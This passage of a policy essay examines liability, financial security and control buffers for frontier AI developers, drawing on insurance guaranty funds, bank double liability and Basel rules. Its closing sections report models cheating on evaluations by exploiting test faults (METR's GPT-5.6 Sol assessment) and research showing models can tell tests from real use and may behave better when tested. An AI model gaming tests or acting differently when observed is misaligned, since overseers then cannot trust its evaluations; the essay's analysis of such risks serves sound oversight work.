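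The largest AI developers would be obvious candidates for a similar exemption. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could easily show that it could pay for a $2 billion accident, and it would object to paying investors $200 million a year or more to guarantee this. But much of its value depends on customers and investors trusting its models, and that trust could disappear after a catastrophe. One developer's disaster could also reduce the value of all the others, much as an industry-wide fall in demand for coal weakened the coal companies' promises together. A regulator would therefore do better to collect the security while developers are rich.

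A coal regulator can estimate the cost of cleaning up a mine from its size and the mining plan. The costs of shutting down an AI developer may be similarly predictable. After a bankruptcy, for example, somebody would have to keep guarding the files that contain the developer's models. A regulator could estimate several years of that expense and require the developer to deposit enough to cover it, without having to predict a catastrophe or decide who had caused one.

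## Liability that reaches other developers or shareholders

The law could give disaster victims a claim on those who still have money afterwards, either the other developers or the failed developer's own shareholders, instead of requiring security beforehand. In the United States, insurers pay claims that a failed rival left unpaid, and until the 1930s the shareholders of a failed bank often had to pay more on top of the price of their shares. These arrangements lock up no money in advance, but the developers or shareholders who are liable may be unable to pay.

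### Friedman's proposal

Friedman proposed in 2025 that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. American reactor owners have a similar duty, but they contribute equally for each reactor, while a developer's share would depend on its riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from compute, revenue from AI products, and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). He compares this to the way the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits at American banks, sets each bank's charge using formulas that combine financial and risk measures.

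Suppose there are four developers, and the formula averages each company's shares of the industry's compute, parameters and revenue. Developer D causes $60 billion of damage but can pay only $6 billion.

| Developer | Compute | Parameters | Revenue | Riskiness | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% | $24bn |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | $18bn |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% | $12bn |
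| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | $6bn |

A, B and C divide the remaining $54 billion in proportion to their riskiness. If C has only $5 billion, it fails too. A and B then have to cover the missing $7 billion, which raises their payments to $28 billion and $21 billion.

Suppose D has a 2 percent chance each year of causing this accident, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. Because D is judgment-proof, the precaution saves it only $60 million a year on average, so D will not buy it. But the precaution saves A $240 million a year on average, so A would gain even if it paid the full cost.

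This is the scheme's main attraction. Friedman expects developers to watch one another, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, and agree on safety practices and outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer that offered more cover to members with better safeguards. Many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance. But D would have to let a rival's engineers examine its models, and it might refuse unless the law or a mutual required it.

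The formula does less to make A improve its own models. A could reduce its payment by using less compute, building smaller models or selling less, but not by improving its safeguards. Friedman himself warns that a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may reach the same capabilities with fewer parameters. His shorter article *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) mentions only compute and revenue.

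### What insurers do when a rival fails

Friedman's model is the state guaranty association, which an insurer must join to get a licence. When a member becomes insolvent, the association pays its customers' claims, usually up to a few hundred thousand dollars each. The state sells the failed insurer's assets, and the association charges the surviving insurers for the shortfall in proportion to their premiums in the state.

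Most states capped this charge at 2 percent of an insurer's premiums a year, according to *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999). Wyoming's current cap is 1 percent, according to NCIGF, the associations' national body. If a law capped developers' yearly contributions at 2 percent of revenue, a company with $60 billion in yearly sales would take 20 years to pay A's $24 billion.

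These charges don't depend on an insurer's risk of failure, and Bohn and Hall found signs that weak insurers took advantage of the guarantee. Customers had little reason to avoid a failing insurer, so it could raise cash quickly by selling more policies. Among insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995, premium income had grown unusually fast before the failure, especially in types of insurance where claims arrive years later. Bohn and Hall examined only companies that failed, so they could not prove that the guarantee caused this growth. In *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, Mayers, Lee and Smith found that insurers' investments became riskier after states adopted guaranty laws, although the increase was significant only for insurers owned by shareholders.

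Rivals evidently did not watch one another closely enough to prevent this, perhaps because the low annual caps left them with too little at stake. A's bill of $24 billion would get much more attention. Part of the problem would not arise with AI. An insurer's customers can leave if they worry that it will fail, and the guarantee removes their reason to. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers and would never have had that choice.

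Exposed companies may sell less or leave the market instead of monitoring. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, compared how the same solvent insurers behaved in states where a troubled rival operated and in states where it did not. The insurers sold less insurance in the exposed states and were more likely to leave them altogether. They cut back even when the rival's failure had nothing to do with a natural disaster, and the cuts were more than twice as large where insurers could not deduct the charges from their state taxes. The economists found no significant effect in New York, where insurers pay into a fund beforehand and a failure does not change what they owe.

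A developer that saw D in trouble might similarly try to reduce its own bill, perhaps by moving revenue to an affiliate outside the scheme. A regulator could make this harder by basing shares on figures several years old, or by charging developers in advance, as New York does.

### When the other developers start to pay

Friedman thinks the cleanest way to limit moral hazard is to make other developers pay only after the responsible developer, D, has used up its own money. D then loses its $6 billion with or without the scheme, so sharing the remaining cost gives it no new reason to be careless. He adds that the public already bears the cost of D's carelessness, and that rivals would have more reason to restrain D if they bore it instead.

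But he also thinks bankruptcy could sometimes do more harm than good. The failed developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets and hire its staff. The law could therefore make the others pay once damages passed a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer could afford, or it could let an official decide.

A low fixed sum would weaken deterrence at the richest developers. Suppose A causes the $60 billion accident and can pay for all of it. If it must, halving a 2 percent risk saves it $600 million a year. If the others pay everything above $2 billion, the saving falls to $20 million, and A will not buy a precaution costing $200 million. Friedman would respond by treating the others' payments as loans that A must repay, or by cutting A off from government grants and legal protections. Full repayment would restore most of A's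 incentive. But if an official makes that decision, a developer that expects protection has less to fear, like a bank that expects a rescue.

### Weak law, collusion and falling share prices

Friedman accepts that shared liability has little effect if courts seldom hold developers liable. If D's victims could win only one case in four, the other three developers' combined saving from D's precaution would fall from $540 million a year to $135 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

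The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It would strengthen the underlying law by making frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm. Victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm.

Shared liability also gives competitors a reason to meet and make agreements that antitrust law may forbid. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably pass the usual American test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove any doubt, he would add an explicit exemption to the statute. But a broad exemption could protect the wrong agreements. For example, if four developers agree to delay their next models for safety reasons, they also avoid the cost of competing.

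The developers might also cooperate after an accident. A, B and C would save $54 billion if D won in court, so they would have good reason to help hide D's carelessness, even though they had good reason to expose it before the accident. A law could reduce this problem by protecting employees who give evidence and requiring developers to keep records of what their models do.

Trout and colleagues note that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt all the frontier companies, which they see as another reason for the industry to police itself. But such an accident would also shrink the money available to victims. Suppose A, B and C could normally pay $40 billion, $30 billion and $5 billion, and D's accident cuts each amount by 60 percent. Together they can now pay only $30 billion of the $54 billion they owe. All three go bankrupt, and the victims are still $24 billion short.

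Letting developers pay over several years, as reactor owners may, would help if the companies regained their value. Capping each developer's contribution could prevent the chain of bankruptcies but would leave victims bearing more of the loss. Bank capital is less exposed to this problem because shareholders have already paid it in.

### Bank shareholders who paid twice

Congress applied double liability to national banks in 1864. If a bank failed, the receiver who wound it up could charge shareholders up to the par value of their shares, roughly what the first buyers had paid. By 1930, 34 states had the same rule for the banks they chartered, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. Ten had ordinary limited liability, Colorado had triple liability, and California had unlimited liability.

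Double liability can deter gambling without making a bank raise more capital. Suppose the example bank's shares have a total par value of 3.74, equal to its capital, and the bank considers the earlier bet that gains 4 or loses 6. Under limited liability, shareholders would gain 0.13 on average. Under double liability, they would also owe the missing 2.26 after a loss, so they would bear the full 6 and refuse the bet. Even if the receiver collected only half of the 2.26, shareholders would lose 4.87, more than the 4 they could gain, and should still refuse.

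*Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) calculates that receivers collected only $95 million of the $181 million they demanded from shareholders. This provided 16 percent of the money paid to depositors and other unsecured creditors, who recovered 63 percent of their claims overall. Receivers collected less than 18 percent of what they demanded at a tenth of the banks where they made such demands, and more than 85 percent at another tenth. Some insiders transferred their shares to associates who could not pay, while secretly keeping control of the shares. Courts closed several such loopholes, for example by making a holding company's shareholders pay when a bank it owned failed.

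Double liability may also have led owners to close weak banks early. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered over 72 years, 5,907 liquidated voluntarily, generally while they could still pay their depositors in full. Managers often owned many of the shares and knew the bank's condition, so they had the motive and the information to close it in time. But banks also close for other reasons, so it is unclear how many of these closures were due to double liability.

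### Did it make banks safer?

Several studies find that extra liability for shareholders reduced bank risk-taking. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) concludes that banks in double-liability states took less risk, although this did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. *Does Skin in the Game Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson) finds that banks whose owners had extra liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital.

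*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, 2021) describes a study by Aldunate and three other economists that compared similar banks in nearby states with different liability rules during the Great Depression. The rate of distress, which included closures, takeovers and emergency share issues, was 29 percent higher at banks with limited liability. The extra money that shareholders owed under stricter liability could not explain the difference, because receivers collected it only after a bank had failed. The two groups also had similar leverage and cash before the Depression. The limited-liability banks might have made riskier loans, gambled more after their first losses, or suffered more withdrawals by worried depositors.

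*Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*, by Anderson, Barth and Choi, compares banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they did not. National banks had double liability in both states, so the economists used them to account for other differences between the states. Before the Depression, double liability had no significant effect on banks' cash or capital ratios. During the Depression, banks with limited liability lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than banks with double liability.

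Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability made shareholders more cautious but depositors less watchful, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Their risk measures were crude and covered only two states, so they could have missed riskier lending. If double liability prevented failures mainly by calming depositors, AI developers would not get that benefit, because they have no depositors. But they also have no depositors who could become less watchful, so the effect on shareholders might be stronger.

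Double liability ended after thousands of banks failed. It had not protected depositors adequately, and federal deposit insurance offered more reliable protection. Shareholders also resented having to pay after losing their investment. A 1933 law let national banks issue new shares without double liability, and a 1935 law let them drop it for existing shares from July 1937.

### Charging the investors in AI developers

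A 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams questions whether AI investors should have limited liability at all. It calls limited liability a privilege the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some form of compensation will deal with the harm companies do to others. That assumption would not hold in the worst AI catastrophes.

The assumption often fails for ordinary companies too, as it did for the victims of PG&E's fires, and limited liability has another justification. It lets people invest in a company without supervising it or checking how wealthy its other shareholders are. The argument still supports attaching conditions to limited liability. For instance, a law could impose double liability on a developer's shareholders unless the company had enough insurance or security. This would help if a cyberattack caused $60 billion in damage, but it would not help with human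 extinction.

Modern shares often have a par value of a fraction of a cent, so an AI version would have to use the price investors paid. If the buyers in Anthropic's November share sale were liable for the same amount again, they would owe about $79 billion, and receivers who collected 52 percent of that would get about $41 billion. That is about twice the $20 billion loss Trout considered, but only about a quarter of 1 percent of the $16 trillion cost of the pandemic.

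Collecting money from an AI developer's shareholders could be harder than it was from local bank shareholders. A court case might last for years while the shares changed hands, so the law would have to set a date for determining who owed the money. It could choose the date of the accident, but informed investors might sell before then. If it chose the model's release date, later buyers would owe nothing. Pension and index funds would own many of the shares, and charging the funds would pass the cost to millions of savers who have almost no influence over safety decisions.

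For a similar reason, Aldunate and colleagues doubt that double liability would work as well at today's banks. They think it worked mainly because managers owned much of the stock, and they favour having decision-makers bear more of the losses, for example by delaying part of their pay and taking it back if the bank fails. The Common Dreams article goes further and suggests that Congress consider making AI executives and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, after a catastrophic failure. Those who certified a model as safe without due care, or overrode safety findings, would not be allowed to pass the cost to the company or its insurers.

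Personal liability would raise little money for victims. A $100 million payment from an executive would cover less than 0.2 percent of the harm from a $60 billion accident. But the liability would fall on someone who could have paid for precautions against the accident. It would add the most deterrence for executives who could sell their shares before the harm came to light, since other executives already stand to lose their holdings if the developer fails.

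## Buffers made of controls instead of money

A developer can also keep a margin of safety in how it tests and uses its models. This margin would not compensate anyone after an accident, but it might prevent one. Engineers build a bridge to hold more than the heaviest load they expect because their estimates may be wrong. A developer could likewise restrict a model more tightly than its test results seem to require, and loosen the restrictions only when it has better evidence.

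*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a formal version modelled on the Basel rules. Macro-prudential rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry. Just as a bank with riskier assets needs more capital, a developer with riskier models would need stronger controls, such as cutting a model off from parts of the network or bringing in outside auditors.

The proposal covers only models that developers use inside their own companies. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most regulation applies only once a product reaches the market. Chatwell's revenue-based reserve would not cover this internal use. Mehta would begin with a voluntary trial, because neither of the two US agencies he suggests for the job can currently require developers to report.

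### Three measures

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is a score for autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is a similar score for reach, meaning how many users and other systems the model could affect. Mehta compares the result to a bank's risk-weighted assets.

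The second measure counts the time that red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, have spent on it:

Cumulative Red-Team Hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Fully independent testers have an independence weight of 1. The access weight is 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can train it further, 0.4 for those who can send it many questions but have no deeper access, and 0.2 for those with ordinary outside access. These weights are placeholders.

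The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows its developer's policies and limits its use of tools when testers try to provoke it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

### A research agent in the strictest tier

Mehta analyzes a hypothetical AI agent that about 400 researchers at a large developer use. The agent has many tools and a lasting memory. It isn't allowed to release code by itself, but it can write to an automated pipeline that feeds code into the company's production systems.

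| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 |

The best estimates multiply to 3.15 × 10²⁵. But Mehta uses the top of each range, so that developers who disclose less face stricter controls. That gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵.

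Mehta blames this on the developer's incomplete disclosure of the agent's tools, which makes the agent's autonomy uncertain, but the uncertainty about reach matters more. If full disclosure showed that the autonomy score was exactly 0.70, the result would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵. If reach were known to be 0.15, the result would be only 3.8 × 10²⁵, even with an autonomy score of 0.85.

In the strictest tier, a model needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of red-teaming. The agent has had 1,680 hours, but most came from the developer's own staff:

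| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The developer must therefore stop the agent from writing to the code pipeline until independent auditors have examined it, and limit which other systems it can write to. The developer is also barred from giving the agent more users or tools. Independent evaluators must test the agent before anyone reconsiders its tier, and this testing adds to the weighted hours.

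The weighting gives the developer a reason to open its models to outsiders. If it had given the contractors and the institute full access, the same 1,680 hours would have counted as 720. But the developer could also make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff. At $200 an hour, that would cost only about $275,000, so a real minimum would have to be much higher. Mehta says a trial would have to set all these thresholds.

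Hours are a poor unit for measuring safety testing that can be automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system in 2026, meant to find at least as many ways around its biological weapons safeguards as hundreds of bug bounty participants combined. The developer would get no credit for this work if machine hours did not count, but could add thousands of hours overnight if they did.

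The number of red-teaming hours also doesn't show what a developer did with the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 developers and found none that committed to using red-team findings in its risk models.

### When one factor is zero

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a model with no reach scores zero however capable it is. A developer could therefore keep its most powerful model in a sealed test environment and need no buffer. Somebody might later connect that model to other systems, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for models above a capability threshold and recalculates the score whenever reach changes.

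The paper gives no figure for the minimum. If the minimum were 0.05, the example agent in a sealed environment would score about 1.3 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the threshold for the strictest tier. A model with ten times the compute would score 1.3 × 10²⁶ and fall well inside that tier.

Recalculating the score helps only if somebody notices that reach has changed. Anthropic would presumably have reported a reach close to zero for the models in its supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests before it discovered that the tests had internet access.

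The paper's formula sets no minimum for autonomy, so a chatbot that cannot act on its own scores zero, even if millions of people use it and it can explain how to make a biological weapon. Mehta designed the formula for misaligned models, and the proposal includes a separate reporting system for findings about weapons. But the controls in the strictest tier depend on the formula, so they would not apply to the chatbot.

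Both scores are also relative to the industry's leaders. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, everyone else's autonomy scores halve. The example agent's Effective Compute-at-Risk then falls from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the strictest tier even though it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this moving scale suitable for monitoring a whole industry, but it is a poor basis for deciding how tightly to control one model.

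### Standard tables and the output floor

An outsider can check training compute fairly well, but autonomy and reach are matters of judgment. With the lowest values in both ranges, the example agent would score 1.65 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of its score with the highest values. A developer that argued successfully for the lowest values could therefore offset almost a fourfold increase in compute.

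Mehta expects developers to try this, as banks did with risk weights, and proposes three remedies. Standard tables would define how to score autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would get the same result. Developers would publish both their own figure and the standard one. Outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

The standard tables are supposed to work like Basel's output floor, which sets a lower limit on modelled risk-weighted assets at 72.5 percent of the standardised figure. Mehta mistakenly describes this limit as a cap. Under a cap, the example bank, with standardised risk-weighted assets of 44, could never have reported more than 31.9, and the rule would have reduced its capital. The mistake does not affect the proposal, which also needs a lower limit.

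Copying the 72.5 percent floor could put the agent in too low a tier, though. Suppose the standard table gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the developer's own estimate is 3.15 × 10²⁵. The floor would raise the developer's figure to 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below the strictest tier. Since controls change abruptly between tiers, a regulator would do better to use the full standard figure.

Publishing both figures would show if a developer's own estimates were always much lower. Mehta adds that a developer could not gain by testing less, because fewer red-team hours mean stricter controls. These measures do little to protect the robustness score, since a model may behave better when it detects a test.

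### Larger developers and faster progress

The world's systemically important banks must hold extra capital because their failure would hurt many others. Mehta proposes a similar category, the Systemically Important AI Institution, for companies whose capabilities, computing power or importance to other businesses would make their failure unusually harmful. These companies would face stricter requirements across the whole company, while small projects would face little more than paperwork. The closest existing rule, in the European Union's AI Act, applies to individual models rather than whole companies.

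A category for companies would cover risks that scores for individual models don't measure. Suppose a developer runs ten agents that each score 4 × 10²⁵. None reaches the strictest tier, but their scores total 4 × 10²⁶, and a single flaw might affect all of them.

Mehta would also tighten controls when AI advances quickly. Basel's countercyclical buffer lets national regulators require extra capital, usually up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, when lending grows unusually fast. For the example bank, that would be up to 1.10 on top of the usual 3.74. Regulators compare credit growth with economic growth, but make the final decision themselves.

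The AI version would use a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast Effective Compute-at-Risk was rising across the systemically important developers. The index would also include progress on tests of AI agents and any results that crossed preset danger thresholds. Officials would have to explain publicly how they responded to the index. They would look back over weeks or a few quarters, instead of the years a credit boom can last. They could tighten controls immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold.

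This is meant to discourage racing, but it would burden every developer. If five developers each have a total score of 4 × 10²⁵ and one doubles its score, the industry's total rises by only 20 percent, and all five face tighter controls. The developer that caused the increase would have little reason to slow down. The index could also miss an advance that all the leaders made together, because their autonomy scores would stay near 1, although the agent tests might reveal it.

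Loosening controls when progress slows is harder to justify. Regulators release a bank's extra capital in a downturn so that the bank can absorb losses and keep lending, but dropping a control does not help a developer absorb losses. If progress stalled just after models became able to disable a power grid, they would still be able to do so. Mehta's main argument for loosening is that rules that relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government. Even after loosening, the ordinary controls for each model would remain.

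### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta names several limits to the analogy. One is that a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, which gives an auditor a way to check the figures, but no such equation exists for AI capability. A developer's autonomy score could be half what it should be without making any other number look wrong.

Banks also have lenders and trading partners who demand better terms for themselves when a bank looks risky. Mehta sees nothing that continuously reprices a developer's risk in this way. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but greater danger to outsiders would lower the share price only if investors expected the company to pay for the harm or lose business because of it.

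A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash. Nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned model has spread to other computers, so the controls have to work before that happens. AI supervisors would also have less time to decide than bank supervisors do, because AI capabilities can change within weeks.

Mehta considers the objection that, without these supports, the ratios and tiers would only look rigorous and might give false assurance. He answers that the measures are a starting point, to be tested and corrected in exercises such as a simulated attempt to steal a model. This is a reasonable argument for trying the measures, but the paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence yet that models with better scores cause less harm.

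Controls also give officials more power than a capital requirement does. An agency that can inspect a developer's most capable models and restrict their use could spy on them, demand secret access or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Mehta would limit what data the agency could collect, allow appeals to courts and make the powers expire unless legislators renewed them.

### Anthropic's sixfold margin

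Anthropic had adopted a simpler margin three years earlier. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) promised a pause that would work only if it noticed the danger in time. Thorough tests are slow, and a model could pass the danger threshold between tests or during one.

Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning. It wanted a dangerous model to require at least six times the effective compute of the model that set off the warning. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power, so a method that improves a model as much as doubling its computing power would counts as a doubling. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

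Suppose the tests give a warning at 100 units of effective compute and danger begins at 600. A model at 99 passes. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396, and gives the warning. Effective compute can still grow by about half before the model becomes dangerous. If Anthropic had tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would have come at 792, when the model would already have been dangerous.

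Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about six months, and the last stretch from 396 to 600 lasts about six weeks. If progress were twice as fast, that stretch would last about three weeks. A fixed margin gives the least time when progress is fastest. This is a better argument for Mehta's surge index than the hope that it would discourage races.

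If a warning led to a pause, Anthropic could resume training once it had concluded that the test was too cautious and written a new one. This left the judgment to Anthropic, which would benefit from resuming.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, after 13 months, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Instead, it had to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" below the danger thresholds. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to test thoroughly.

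*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested measuring the margin between safety levels in terms of probability instead. If the higher level began at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the lower would begin at one in a million. This would tie the margin directly to harm, but a developer would have to estimate probabilities that nobody can check.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that it did so partly because models had come close to danger thresholds and tests could not settle whether they had crossed them. In biology, the tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. But a margin is most useful in this situation, because the developer has to act before it is certain. The 2024 policy had such a margin, since it required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless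 the company could show otherwise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no safety margin in compute. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. It commits to delaying work only on models that could largely automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

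Restoring the old margin would not solve everything. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If a dangerous ability can appear within a single fourfold increase in scale, a test at the start may give no warning.

### Which functions of capital controls can perform

Controls cannot absorb losses. If the example agent damaged another company's systems, the restrictions on it would provide no money for repairs. Capital also covers losses from any cause, including those nobody foresaw, whereas each control guards only against particular kinds of accident. Keeping the agent out of the code pipeline would not stop it from misleading the researchers who use it.

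But controls can make risky growth expensive, perhaps more expensive than a reserve would. Chatwell's top tier would cost a developer with $60 billion of revenue an extra $720 million a year. If a new model would add a tenth to that revenue, a six-week delay would cost about as much in lost sales. The developer could avoid the delay by testing earlier or limiting what the model can do, so the controls would reward precautions directly. They would also work for disasters that left nobody to pay or receive compensation.

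Controls are most useful for giving people time to act. A bank whose capital falls into its buffer must cut payouts such as dividends while it can still pay its debts. Similarly, a developer whose model triggers an early warning can pause while the model is still fairly safe. This depends on the tests giving the warning early enough, just as the bank's buffer depends on honest accounts.

A developer can also drop a voluntary control much more easily than a bank can pay out its required capital. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause resembles the limit on new users in Mehta's example, but Anthropic chose it and can decide when to end it. The pause also does not, by itself, restrict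 how the company uses those models internally.

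## Which AI risk measures can be manipulated, and what could back them up

Most schemes for AI developers need somebody to measure how dangerous a model is. Chatwell's tiers depend on evaluations, Mehta's controls depend partly on a robustness score, and insurers may have to set premiums from safety tests. A developer with better results would save money or face fewer restrictions, so it has the same reason the German banks had to want a low risk figure.

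A dangerous model can get good test results. The developer may publish only the favourable ones, the test may be faulty, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. Banks have versions of the first two problems, but the third has no counterpart in a loan book, because a mortgage borrower does not become more likely to repay when the bank estimates the risk.

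### Publishing the best result

Some of the clearest evidence that developers select results comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which they want high scores. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

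Publishing only the top-scoring version raises the published score even if every version is equally good. If chance typically moves a measured rating 10 points away from the true one, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may reflect a better model. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had questioned how the site treated its models.

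A developer that had to hold a reserve would want low danger scores, and selective reporting could lower scores as easily as it can raise them. Suppose each version of a dangerous model has an independent 20 percent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer tests five versions and reports only one result, the chance that at least one passes is 67 percent. A regulator could prevent most of this by making developers register their tests in advance and report every result. Singh and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the leaderboard, which would also bar developers from withdrawing scores.

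Developers' safety reports have not been complete enough for outsiders to check for selective reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests. All three gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

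### Faulty tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to measure their models' progress. A model solves a problem if its solution passes automatic tests. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The most common flaw was that the tests required something the problem had not mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

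That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the full set. A perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score about 84 percent, while the best models had reached 80.9 percent. But every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so it must have been trained on those tasks, an advantage the programmer would lack.

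OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review put the figure at 27.4 percent, and human engineers put it at 34.1 percent. Some checks were too strict, and others accepted incomplete solutions. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the audit makes it hard to know how much of that rise was real.

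These faults in tests of programming skill were unintentional, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them. But OpenAI also uses such results in decisions about safety, and its first audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it would mostly find faults that make scores too low. If a reserve depended on a safety test, a developer would have more reason to investigate a bad result than a good one. JPMorgan's staff overlooked their spreadsheet error for much the same reason.

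If every developer used the same faulty test, they would also all make the same mistake, much as European banks did when Greek bonds carried a zero risk weight.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June the evaluator METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

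| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a regulator set reserves in proportion to the time horizon, a developer that needed 1 billion dollars under METR's usual method would need about 24 billion if cheating counted as success. METR's usual method could also reward cheating, because a model that cheated more often might look less capable, and its developer would then need a smaller reserve.

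METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A supervisor that set reserves would need more independence and its own source of data.

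### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell a test from real use. The researchers gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

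This shows that the models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The transcripts of real use also came from public sources, so they may differ from those of a developer's own customers.

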